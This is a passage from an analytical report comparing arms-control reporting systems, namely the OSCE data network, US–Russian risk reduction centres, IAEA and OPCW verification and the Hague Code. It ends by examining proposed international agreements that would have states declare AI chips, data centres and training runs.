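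Gavrilov defended the decision on the grounds that Czechia had suspended its commitments towards Russia and that Ukraine had refused to take part in the exchange. He also accused the Netherlands of dropping Russia from its list of recipients, and 29 states of sending certain notifications late. Since he was trying to justify his government's refusal, he would probably have named any other states he knew had cut Russia off.

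An official from one OSCE state told Rosa Hernández that fifty states had delivered their data by February 2023. Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine had data "on delay", Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing for years, and Russia had refused. Armenia has repeatedly announced a delay of unspecified length, citing its conflict with Azerbaijan, and last sent its data in December 2019.

### Leaving one state off the list

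Selective distribution needs no special technology. An officer in Prague can keep a message from Moscow by leaving Russia off the list of recipients. The network works as designed and delivers 55 copies instead of 56, but the sender has broken a commitment to inform all the other states.

*Implementation of OSCE politico-military commitments* (Kravchenko, 2025) gives the most detailed public list of such cases. Vladimir Kravchenko, a member of the Russian delegation, told the Forum in June 2025 that Czechia and Ukraine had not sent Russia their calendars of exercises or the number of evaluation visits they would accept. By his account, Slovakia and France had left out a notice of the current year's activities, and Ireland had left out the number of visits it would accept. He also listed, with reference numbers, five invitations that had not reached Russia. Estonia, France, Germany and Czechia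 had invited other states to observe military activities, and the Netherlands had invited them to a conference of verification agencies in Amsterdam.

Most of this concerns invitations and routine notices, not the location of brigades. A government that doesn't invite Russian officers keeps them away from its training grounds, but it hardly conceals that the exercise is happening. Kravchenko may have left out other cases, since his complaints were about Western countries and what he called their protégés. He did not mention Armenia, Kyrgyzstan or Uzbekistan, though none of them sent anyone a calendar, according to the US State Department.

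Kravchenko knew a surprising amount about messages that Russia had not received. He could have inferred from a gap in Germany's running numbers that Russia was missing the tenth message of the year, but not that it was an invitation to observe troops. Another recipient may have told Moscow, or a summary from the Conflict Prevention Centre may have listed the messages. Either way, leaving a state off the recipient list evidently doesn't keep it from learning what the others received.

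Russia used the same problem to defend its own refusal. Gavrilov wrote that if Russia sent its data to anyone, the data would "for sure end up in the hands of" Czechia and Ukraine. This is probably true, since a sender can't stop recipients from forwarding a file. A government that wants to hide its data from one state has to trust all the others or send to nobody. Czechia chose to trust the others. Russia sent to nobody, so countries that had sent Russia their own returns received nothing back.

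Some of Russia's complaints were wrong. Kravchenko accused the United States of sending two notices late. A week later, the *U.S. Statement for the Forum for Security Co-operation* (United States Mission to the OSCE, 2025) cited network receipts showing that Russia had opened one notice on 14 November 2024 and the other on 27 November, both before they were due. So in late 2024, more than two and a half years into the war, the United States was still sending messages to Russia, and someone at the Russian station was still opening them. The receipts also settled the dispute within a week, when it might otherwise have come down to one delegation's word against another's.

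Douglas sorts the 57 states into three groups. The great majority report reliably to everyone. Others, mainly those on NATO's eastern border with Russia, still formally carry out the agreements but withhold sensitive information from certain states, a practice known as "adapted implementation". The remaining states are passive and answer only partly, selectively or not at all.

She doesn't publish a list of the states in each group, and some are hard to place. Czechia behaves like the states on the eastern border but has no border with Russia. The groups reflect what states send more than why, so Ukraine and Uzbekistan would both belong among the states that don't fully report, although Ukraine stopped because of an invasion and Uzbekistan last sent its force data in February 2003.

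### What Russia and Belarus have sent since

Russia last delivered annual force data on 15 December 2021. It seems to have answered the yearly questionnaire on democratic control of armed forces for longer, since Douglas dates the end of its replies to 2024. According to the US State Department (2025), Russia's only Vienna Document messages during 2024 were quarterly summaries of the notifications it had sent. These apparently listed only earlier summaries. They contained no military information but showed that the Russian station could still send messages.

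In May 2025 the Forum's Estonian chair used the reminder procedure for missing returns to write to Russia three times about its defence plans, the questionnaire and the global exchange. Russia answered each letter but sent none of the data. Kravchenko defended this as reciprocity. He also claimed that Russia's opponents had passed information about military and civilian sites to a "third party", evidently Ukraine, which had used it for attacks.

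The second reason has some merit, because a country at war benefits from hiding the locations of its brigades from its enemy. But Western governments already had the locations from the 2021 return, and they have satellites. A new return would have helped them mainly with units that had moved or formed since then. A state can also keep reporting during a conflict. The US State Department judged that Azerbaijan met all its Vienna Document commitments in 2024, while Armenia reported nothing. By then, however, Azerbaijan had retaken the disputed territory, so being open was less risky.

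The reciprocity argument is weaker. Russia halted inspections in January 2022, before the invasion and the Czech and Ukrainian steps that Gavrilov later cited. Those steps may explain when Russia stopped sending data, but they were responses to its invasion.

Belarus, by contrast, returned to compliance. The United States, which has little sympathy for Belarus, found that it broke several commitments in 2022 but met all of them in 2023, and raised no new concerns in 2024. In 2025 Belarus used the network to announce the Zapad exercise. Graef reports that its officials have also joined Vienna Document training in Central Asia alongside officers from France, Germany and Italy. Belarus may have decided that reporting does it little harm and helps it answer accusations of secrecy. Its neighbours again receive data on its army, but not on the Russian units that might return to Belarus, from which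 Russia launched part of the invasion.

Russia had given no public sign by late 2026 that it would resume its returns. In June the OSCE described the network as in service and the Vienna Document as binding on all 57 states, but did not say which states were sending what. It also announced that all 57 had agreed to hold the Annual Security Review Conference that month. This was progress, since they had failed to agree on their annual politico-military meetings in 2024, but holding a conference does not commit Russia to send anything.

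### Broken links and broken promises

A state may stop reporting because its equipment has failed or because its government has decided to stop. Six cases show which reason is more common. Most of the details come from the US State Department's reports for 2022 and 2024.

| State | Latest annual force data | Connection to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | December 2021 | Working in November 2024 |
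| Ukraine | Announced in November 2022 that it could not take part in the next exchange | Working when it sent that notice |
| Armenia | December 2019 | Probably working, since it has announced delays |
| Kyrgyzstan | Data for January 2014 | Disconnected |
| Uzbekistan | February 2003 | Not public |
| Turkmenistan | Resumed in December 2022, for the first time since 2015 | Restored in December 2022 |

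The network was available to Russia, Ukraine and probably Armenia, but their governments chose not to send. A faulty link mattered only in Central Asia, where it was just part of the problem. American officials visited Turkmenistan and Kyrgyzstan in October 2022 to encourage them to report. Turkmenistan sent experts abroad for training, worked with the OSCE on its connection and delivered its data within two months. By 2024 it was accepting every inspection other states requested, while Kyrgyzstan was still disconnected at the end of that year. Technical help seems to work quickly if a government wants to report but achieve little otherwise.

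### Whether the system failed

Douglas found that many politicians regard the OSCE's military agreements as "fair-weather instruments" or relics. The events of February 2022 strongly support this view. Russia massed an invasion force without announcing it, refused an inspection, denied in writing that anything significant was happening and skipped the meetings where it would have had to explain itself. The network delivered the questions and Russia's denials, but this exchange did not slow the invasion.

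Glod argues that the Vienna Document is meant to prevent accidental conflict and can't stop a state that is determined to invade. Douglas similarly notes that the rules weren't designed to prevent wars of aggression. That is a fair defense, but it doesn't excuse the whole system. The rules were supposed to make it difficult to gather a large force without explanation, and Russia did so without penalty under the Vienna Document itself. The system also had weaknesses before 2022. According to Glod, Russia and Belarus often used up their visit quotas early in the year by inviting each other, which left other countries few chances to inspect them.

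The years after the invasion weaken the case for the system more, because they brought the kind of accident it was meant to handle. In September 2022 a Russian fighter reportedly fired two missiles at a British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea. Six months later another Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone near Crimea, and the Americans brought the drone down in the sea. The Vienna Document has a procedure for reporting and explaining hazardous military incidents, preferably over the network. Glod writes that as of March 2025 no state had ever used this procedure. According to Graef, no state had used the procedure for questions about unusual activity since March 2022 either. The multilateral channel was open, but he adds that governments manage incidents like these mainly through bilateral channels, if at all.

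Military advisers and inspectors see the record differently. Douglas found that those she spoke to did not dispute the value of the multilateral procedures and broadly agreed that the work should continue. She attributes this partly to a shared military identity. They also have a professional interest in continuing the work. But much of what they describe can be checked. Fifty states delivered their data in the first winter of the war, Turkmenistan came back, and Belarus returned to compliance.

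The weekly inspections and visits elsewhere in Europe also support them, though less than you might expect from how many there are. An inspection between two friendly countries keeps the inspectors in practice, but their governments learn little from it that they couldn't learn by asking. The Balkans are a better test, because the countries there had recently fought each other. The OSCE reports that Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia have carried out more than 830 inspections under their own arms control agreement since 1996, which is about 28 a year. These countries and their predecessors have also destroyed over 10,000 heavy weapons.

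However, those inspections began after a peace settlement, with binding limits and close OSCE supervision. They show that former enemies can build an exchange once the fighting ends, but not that keeping an exchange going during a war makes a later agreement easier to reach.

One-way notices may have more immediate value. By the OSCE's account, the Soviet leaders who felt threatened during the war scare of 1983 most needed the reassurance of advance notice. An American notice can still reassure Russia if Russia reads it, even when Russia sends nothing in return. On this view, a state that leaves Russia off its list of recipients gives up an easy way to reassure a nervous neighbour. Its government may reply that Russia is hostile rather than nervous, and would use the information to plan an attack. That objection is stronger for the location of a brigade than for the dates of an exercise.

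If Russia and Ukraine reach a lasting ceasefire, the stations, formats and databases will already be in place, but negotiators will lack a usable starting figure for Russia's army. Russia's last return dates from 15 December 2021, and by Graef's count it had lost more than 13,000 major land weapons in the war by March 2025.

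## Bilateral risk reduction centres and reporting to an agency

Russia has not sent the other OSCE states annual force data since December 2021, but its foreign ministry said in August 2026 that Russia still warns the United States before launching long-range missiles. The two governments have a separate channel for these warnings, a direct link between offices in Washington and Moscow called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

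Instead of a shared network, states can either use a direct link of this kind or report to an international agency, which checks the reports with its own inspectors.

### The American and Russian centres

In 1983 a working group led by two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed centres that would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that the group also wanted the centres to be used for discussing nuclear doctrine and for staying in contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism. The agreement of 15 September 1987 limited them to passing on the notifications that other treaties required. Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had cut the plan down to keep Congress out of the negotiations. CIA reports from the talks suggest that the Soviet delegation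 was at least partly responsible, since it insisted that the centres deal only with nuclear matters.

The American centre began work on 1 April 1988, according to the U.S. State Department, and exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year. These came under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles and a 1988 agreement on notifying each other of ballistic missile launches. Later treaties could use the same link, so negotiators only had to agree on the new messages. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged over 25,000 notifications.

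The U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes how the office in Washington works. Officers staff it in three eight-hour shifts, and one officer on duty must always know Russian. Other parts of the government give the centre drafts of the notifications they want to send. An officer checks each draft for correct format and treaty compliance, other staff review it, and the centre sends it within the time the treaty allows. Officers translate incoming messages and send them to the agencies concerned, telephoning first if a message is urgent.

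On direct links, the United States always writes in English and leaves translation to the recipient. On the OSCE network, the sender is supposed to consider whether the recipients need a translation. Each rule suits its setting, because a centre on a direct link can employ people who know the other side's language, while few of the OSCE's smaller governments could staff a night shift in six languages.

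The two centres test their link every two hours, with a person at each end, so the staff would discover a broken link within about two hours. The signal travels by satellite and undersea cable, and the American centre has two back-up sites, according to a late 2023 article in TIME. A successful test shows that the link works and that somebody is on duty, but not that a particular notification arrived. The sender needs confirmation from the other centre for that, and if the two sides disagree, no server in a third country keeps a log they can consult.

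### One office, several channels

The American centre also handles OSCE traffic. In 1991 the U.S. National Security Council told it to run the American station on the network of the CSCE, as the OSCE was then called. The State Department says this traffic falls under the Vienna Document, the CFE Treaty and the Treaty on Open Skies. By 2020 the centre worked in all six of the OSCE's working languages, according to the State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*.

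In 1994 and 1995 the centre added direct links with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, because all three had inherited Soviet nuclear weapons. In 1997 it connected to the agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, and in 2010 it began e-mailing notices of missile launches to a contact point in Vienna. It now also handles cyber incidents, and in 2021 the government renamed it the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (Gamberini, 2024) still lists conventional arms control among the subjects the centre covers.

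Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained the centre's message counts from its director. These are the largest categories for 2022.

| Agreement | Channel | Received | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Direct link with Russia | 891 | 1,182 |
| Vienna Document | OSCE network | 1,561 | 36 |
| CFE Treaty | OSCE network | 844 | 55 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Link with the agency in The Hague | 77 | 122 |
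| Hague Code on missiles | Contact point in Vienna | 66 | 114 |

About 70% of the messages the centre received came under the two OSCE agreements, while almost 80% of those it sent went to Russia under New START. A state on a shared network receives far more messages than it sends, because all the others send to it, whereas each side of a direct link sends roughly as much as it receives. The United States sent 36 Vienna Document messages and received an average of 28 from each of the other 56 OSCE states. The centre must have counted a message to all the states only once, since counting every recipient would have produced more than 36 from a single notice.

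The Russian centre, which belongs to the defence ministry, has also handled messages under the Vienna Document and the Treaty on Open Skies. A government that already has a direct link can therefore use a shared network as well. Its officers are already on duty, and a second terminal adds little to the cost. A small country without such a centre has to staff night shifts for the OSCE network alone.

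The American centre operates mainly under presidential directives and the agreements it serves. A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 8086, would establish it in law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*.

### Whether the centres have prevented anything

Gottemoeller and Zhukov use two episodes to argue that the centres reduce the risk of accidental war. One was on 11 September 2001, when the United States raised the alert level of its forces, which Russia might have mistaken for preparations to attack. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down because a hijacked plane had hit the building, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent a message through the centre to say that the alert "is not directed at Russia". No treaty required this message, and no format existed for it.

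In the other episode, from 1995, nobody used a centre. Norway told the Russian foreign ministry that it was about to launch a research rocket, but for unknown reasons the notice did not reach the defence ministry. Russian radar operators saw an unexplained missile, and President Boris Yeltsin put the country's nuclear forces on high alert. The two authors think a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people.

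That is plausible, because the Russian centre is inside the ministry that needed to know. But the failure in 1995 happened within the Russian government, after Norway's message had arrived. A better link between capitals would not have helped if its messages had gone to the same desk in the foreign ministry. In 2001, Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush and offer help, so he might not have misread the alert even without the message. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge little public evidence of cause and effect. Gottemoeller is a former under secretary of state for arms control, so she can be expected to think well of the centres.

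### What the two centres still exchange

New START notifications continued through the first year of the war in Ukraine. Russia sent 891 in 2022, more than in 2020 or 2021, although inspections had stopped during the pandemic. In December 2022 it failed to deliver its Vienna Document data on conventional forces, and on 21 February 2023 it suspended New START. The nuclear exchange, which used a direct link, therefore lasted only about ten weeks longer than the conventional forces exchange, which used the shared network. The Russian government decided to stop both exchanges while the equipment was still working.

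The United States kept sending its New START notifications for a few months in the hope that Russia would return. On 1 June 2023 it stopped giving Russia some of this information, including the locations of its missiles and launchers, according to Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023). It also stopped sharing telemetry, the technical data a missile transmits during a test flight. Later that year, American officials told TIME that Russia's messages would probably fall to less than 10% of their 2019 level.

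Withholding notifications in retaliation is simpler between two states than among 57. When Washington stopped sending New START notifications, Moscow lost the information and no other government was affected. On the OSCE network, a state that leaves Russia off its list has to trust all the other recipients not to pass the notification on. A state cut off from a direct link, however, has no third party to ask for the missing information. Russia had none under New START, whereas Belarus could still pass it CFE data after 2015.

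In September 2025 Russia proposed that both countries observe New START's main limits for another year after it expired. The United States did not reply, and the treaty ended in February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The launch notices come under a separate 1988 agreement, so they did not end with the treaty. On 5 March 2026, the day after an American test of a Minuteman III missile, a reporter asked the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, whether Washington had given notice. He said the 1988 agreement "is working", as quoted in B92's *Moscow admits* (2026). The Russian foreign ministry said on 22 August that it gives the United States such notices on a mutual basis (RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026)).

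In late 2026, the centres therefore probably exchange mostly launch notices, line tests and messages about maintenance. They may also still exchange a few messages under two older treaties on nuclear testing, which accounted for eight messages in each direction every year from 2017 to 2022.

The launch notices have probably survived because withholding them is dangerous for the sender. If Russia tested a missile without warning, American officers might have minutes to decide whether it was an attack, and Russia would suffer if they decided wrongly. A notice also reveals little, since the other side's satellites and radars will detect the launch anyway. By contrast, the New START data that is no longer exchanged mostly helped the recipient, who learned where the sender's missiles were.

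### Reporting to inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. A state with a full safeguards agreement keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports changes in its stock to the agency within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred. It also measures its stock from time to time and reports the result.

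The basic check is a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 1,000 kg of enriched uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg. It should have 1,050 kg left. If it measures 1,046 kg, 4 kg are unaccounted for. The cause may be an imprecise scale, material stuck in the pipes or theft, and the agency has to judge whether 4 kg is more than normal measurement error. Inspectors can weigh containers themselves, take samples and check the agency's seals and cameras.

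The agency can also compare reports from two countries. If the factory's government reports a shipment of 250 kg and the buyer's government reports that only 240 kg arrived, the agency sees the gap, although neither government has seen the other's accounts. OSCE states can compare only data they have sent to one another, which is one reason a state that distrusts its neighbours might prefer an agency. According to Schaller (2021), in *Strengthening the Role of the OSCE in Times of Increased Tensions*, the IAEA keeps the underlying data confidential and reports only its overall conclusions.

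The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, works in a similar way. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declare any chemical weapons they hold, as well as civilian factories that make or use certain chemicals. They update the industrial declarations every year. These may contain trade secrets, so the OPCW introduced an encrypted system, Secure Information Exchange, that lets governments submit them electronically. Before that, governments delivered them by hand on paper and discs. The system connects each government to the OPCW and does not let governments write to one another. But the Convention entitles the other parties to see the declarations, so the OPCW is less closed than the IAEA.

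The two agencies also differ in who decides whether a state has broken the rules. The IAEA makes its own assessment and can report a violation to its Board of Governors and the United Nations Security Council. The OPCW's inspectors report what they found, and the member states decide whether it amounts to a violation.

The Convention also lets any party that suspects a violation demand an inspection at short notice. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes, within 12 hours. In the OSCE, by contrast, a single government can block a decision. The rule has had little practical effect so far, since no party demanded such an inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared making an accusation that the inspectors could not confirm.

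Neither agency can force a country to admit its inspectors. Both depend on the host's cooperation or on pressure from the Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, France and the United Kingdom each have a veto. Inspections are also expensive. Schaller gives these figures for 2018.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 2,195 | 297 |
| Cost of all verification work | About €139 million | Nearly €28 million |
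| Cost divided by inspections | About €63,000 | About €94,000 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the totals include spending on cameras, laboratories and people who read declarations. But the IAEA spent more on verification alone in 2018 than the OSCE plans to spend in total in 2027.

### A relay without inspectors

States adopted the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation in 2002 as a political commitment, and 145 countries now take part. They promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. Austria, as the Immediate Central Contact, receives each notice and makes it available to the other participants. The Code has no inspectors or network of special stations. The American centre used e-mail when it began sending notices in 2010.

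This arrangement handles a growing number of messages. The notices the American centre sent under the Code increased from 46 in 2017 to 114 in 2022, probably because American companies were launching many more satellites. The centre recorded no incoming notices in 2017 or 2018, but 66 in 2022. Other countries did launch rockets in 2017 and 2018, so either they did not announce the launches or, more likely, their notices reached Washington by another route.

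The Code can manage without inspectors because a launch is hard to hide. If a government fires a rocket on a different day from the one it announced, other countries' radars and satellites will show the discrepancy, whereas they would not reveal an undeclared tank in a shed.

A dispute in August 2026 showed the limits of a voluntary code. China, which does not take part in the code, had test-fired a missile from a submarine in July. On 11 August, 41 governments complained, without naming China, that recent tests in the Pacific had not followed the usual practice. They called for at least 24 hours' notice of launches, including the type of missile, time window, launch area and planned direction (Finland's Foreign Ministry, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026).

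China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that his country had shown "goodwill" by giving advance notice at all (Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026)). The next day a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the 41 governments of double standards (Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026)). Both sides may be right about the facts, since China could have given notice that was too late or too vague for the others. Calling the notice goodwill implies that China was free to give less. Russia said the statement was not aimed at it, because it already had an arrangement with the United States.

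Gottemoeller and Zhukov had proposed bringing China in through new risk reduction centres in Britain, France and China, which would exchange launch notices with the American and Russian centres. Russia already has launch notification agreements with both the United States and China, so the five governments could begin by comparing the formats. Later they could move from direct links to a small shared network on one technical platform. Gottemoeller and Zhukov expected China to need persuading, because its officials are not used to sending routine messages without approval from above, and the argument in August suggests that China still needs persuading.

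### The four designs compared

| | Shared network (OSCE) | Direct link (US–Russian centres) | Agency (IAEA, OPCW) | Central contact (Hague Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a message? | Every state the sender selects, normally all | The other centre | The agency | Austria, which passes it to all participants |
| Who can read it? | The recipients, and probably staff in Vienna | The two governments | Agency staff; at the OPCW, other parties can see declarations | Austria and all participants |
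| Who checks it? | Other states, through visits and their own intelligence | The other state, through any inspections the treaty allows and its own satellites | The agency's inspectors | Nobody officially; other states can observe launches |
| Who pays? | All states for the centre, each for its own stations | Each government for its own centre | Member states, through the agency's budget | Austria runs the contact point; each state prepares its own notices |
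| How does a new party join? | It joins the OSCE and connects a station | It negotiates a new link with each partner | It accepts the treaty, concludes any further agreement needed and starts declaring | It subscribes to the Code |
| What happens when two parties fall out? | One may leave the other off its list; the rest still receive | The exchange may stop, except under agreements both still observe | Both can keep reporting to the agency, unless one shuts it out | Each can keep sending to Austria, or stop |

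Agencies cope best with quarrels between two members, because neither has to send anything to the other. India, for example, can let the IAEA inspect a reactor without giving Pakistan a list of its reactors. But if a state quarrels with the agency itself, every other government can be left without information at once. On the OSCE network, no single break has that effect unless the servers fail.

The designs also differ in speed. An inspector's report on a factory may take weeks, which is too slow for a radar officer who has just detected a missile. A direct link can deliver a warning in minutes but cannot show whether it is true. Governments therefore use several designs together, and the American centre is connected to all four kinds of system. Its staff have also consulted regularly with the Russian centre, the OSCE and the OPCW to solve technical problems, according to the U.S. State Department's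 *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*.

### Should the OSCE have its own inspectors?

Schaller, who has worked on arms control at the German foreign ministry, wanted to combine two of these designs. In January 2021 he proposed that the OSCE carry out fact-finding missions and investigations for its members, using the IAEA and the OPCW as models. He started from a gap in the Vienna Document, which lets states question each other about unusual military activity but makes nobody responsible for checking whether the replies are true. The foreign minister chairing the OSCE at the time is supposed to mediate, but has only the information the two sides provide.

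Thirteen months later, Belarus and its Baltic neighbours went through this procedure. Under Schaller's plan, an OSCE team could have asked to see the troops and reported to all the states.

He gives two reasons to prefer such a team to inspectors from a neighbouring country. First, an impartial team has less reason to misreport what it finds. A neighbour might keep a finding secret while it prepares countermeasures, or exaggerate it to isolate an opponent. Second, other governments are more likely to believe an impartial team, so a state that rejects its findings or refuses to let it in reveals more about its intentions.

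The second argument is weaker when a government has already decided to go to war. Russia could have given an OSCE team the same Covid-19 excuse that it gave Latvia in 2022, and the refusal would have added little to what Western governments already knew from satellites. An impartial team would probably be more useful when a government has nothing to hide but its neighbours do not believe it.

Consensus is a bigger obstacle, because if all 57 states had to approve each mission, the state under suspicion could veto it. Schaller suggests a simple majority, a consensus that excludes one state, or giving the Secretary General or a special representative the power to send a team. But adopting any of these changes would itself require consensus. A state could also approve the new procedure and later block its funding, since the budget requires everyone's agreement. The OSCE's civilian monitoring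 mission in Ukraine, which began in 2014, had to close in 2022 because Russia would not agree to extend its mandate.

To get around part of this problem, Schaller suggests that individual states could sign agreements with the OSCE that give its teams access in advance, as they do with the IAEA. Willing states could then start without waiting for the others, but most of them would be the states that worry their neighbours least.

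Inspectors could also damage the OSCE's existing work. The Conflict Prevention Centre can collect data from hostile governments partly because it draws no conclusions from the data. If OSCE inspectors began accusing states of lying, some states might stop sending theirs. The OPCW's division of labour would reduce this risk, because inspectors would report how many tanks they had counted and leave accusations to governments.

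There is also a case for keeping national inspectors. In *The Future of European Arms Control and the OSCE*, Zagorski, who works at a Russian state research institute, proposes that Ukrainian and Russian teams inspect the areas near the front after a ceasefire in Ukraine, because direct contact could gradually build trust. He would add an unarmed international mission to give an objective account and help prevent incidents. If the mission replaced the national teams, officers from both armies would lose one of their few reasons to meet.

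Zagorski calls his plan very ambitious. He doubts that either Russia or NATO will consider wider limits on conventional forces before carrying out their current military plans. NATO adopted its new strategy in 2022 and usually needs five or six years to put one into practice, so it would finish in 2027 or 2028 at the earliest.

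## What proposed AI compute agreements would have states report

Arms control agreements usually start from something states can count, such as brigades, missiles or kilograms of uranium. Detailed proposals for international AI agreements usually count chips. They deal with AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models.

No agreement in force in late 2026 limits AI compute or requires states to report it to one another. The proposals come from researchers, who describe what governments could do if they wanted a deal. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) assumes committed support from the main decision-makers. It adds that the United States might not need an agreement if it could keep its lead through strong export controls on chips and very strong security for its models.

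### Why the proposals count chips

Developers need data and algorithms as well as chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that chips are easier to control because they are physical. An engineer can copy an algorithm onto a memory stick, but 10,000 chips need a large building and a large power supply. Governments could also try to track electricity, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) argues for tracking chips instead, because electricity has so many other uses that tracking it would intrude on people who have nothing to do with AI.

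Few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors and that three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count new chips before anyone sold them.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Governments could locate more using sales records and spies, but a state's first declaration would probably still include many chips that other states couldn't locate themselves.

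The number of chips a project uses also becomes a poorer measure of its danger every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of calculations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 900 chips today would need 100 in two years. A chip threshold that covers every dangerous project when states sign an agreement could soon miss some dangerous projects.

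### A draft with deadlines

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks. They wrote a full draft agreement, with commentary. The agreement would set up a coalition led by the United States and China, and would create a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, to receive declarations.

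The draft measures computing capacity in H100s, a type of chip made by Nvidia. A state would have to declare every cluster (a group of linked or neighbouring chips) with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, the state would send the agency a register listing each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days, whereas OSCE states report their brigades once a year. The shorter interval makes sense because a company can buy or move thousands of chips within weeks.

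A state would also announce each planned transfer of AI chips, even within its own borders, at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval. The draft doesn't seem to require a separate notice when construction of a data centre begins, so other states might not be officially told of a new site until two weeks before the chips arrived. Satellites would probably have shown the building work long before then.

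The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Before starting a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, the state would report it to the agency and supply the code, the data and an estimate of the total calculations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft sets no minimum notice period, but this matters little if a run can't start without approval.

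By the authors' figures, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A cluster too small to declare could therefore hardly complete a banned run, but a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete one in under three hours. States could not catch such a run from a register they receive every 90 days, so the draft also provides for continuous monitoring of declared sites, for example by inspectors and cameras.

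In theory, the same data centre could finish a reportable run every 100 seconds, or 864 a day, which is more than half the number of Vienna Document messages the American risk reduction centre received in all of 2022. In practice, most chips would be busy running existing models, and the need for approval would slow new training. Even so, the lower threshold could produce far more reports than inspectors could read properly. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and they would let the agency's head change some thresholds at once, for up to 30 days, if waiting would be dangerous. The OSCE states, by contrast, have kept the same troop threshold for exercises since at least 1999.

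A state that doubted another's compliance would write to it and copy the agency's head and the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. The other state would have to acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Vienna Document allows 48 hours for an explanation. Scher and colleagues compared their five-day deadline with the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention and think even five may be too long.

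### Who would see the declarations

Under the draft, the agency would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Other states would have no such right, though the Executive Council could share sensitive information with states it chose. Brazil, for example, would send its register to the agency, which would pass it to the United States and China, but Brazil might never see theirs. On the OSCE network, by contrast, a small state such as San Marino is entitled to the same annual data as the United States.

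Taiwan would be an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China regards it as part of its own territory and would be very unlikely to accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's existing agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which Taiwan admits the agency's inspectors.

A register of data centres could also be used as a list of targets. The draft allows "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, against a state that appears to be building superintelligence. A government would be giving the location of its chips to the countries best able to destroy them. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar danger. But both of those countries could retaliate, and most countries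 with data centres could not.

The draft gives little detail on how messages would travel and does not describe a communications network between governments. The agency would maintain secure and confidential channels for people reporting violations, and could approve "secure mechanisms" for examining code and data away from the training site.

Its appendices describe a more gradual approach. The United States and China would set up hotlines, and later secure channels between senior officials for AI and cyber security. Once a year, they would confidentially tell each other the capabilities of their most consequential AI systems, the hardware that runs them, and the location and size of their data centres. They would also announce major training runs in advance. Other countries could start by voluntarily reporting how many large data centres and models they have, using standard formats based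 on the American and Chinese ones. This version looks much more like the OSCE's exchanges than the full draft, since states would inform each other and nobody would need permission to train a model.

### Declaring what the chips are used for

Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at the research institute RAND, propose a much higher threshold, covering only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Companies that own or use this much compute would make two confidential declarations, one about their clusters and one about what they used them for. The proposal doesn't specify how often. The declarations could go to a government body or a third party, such as an international agency.

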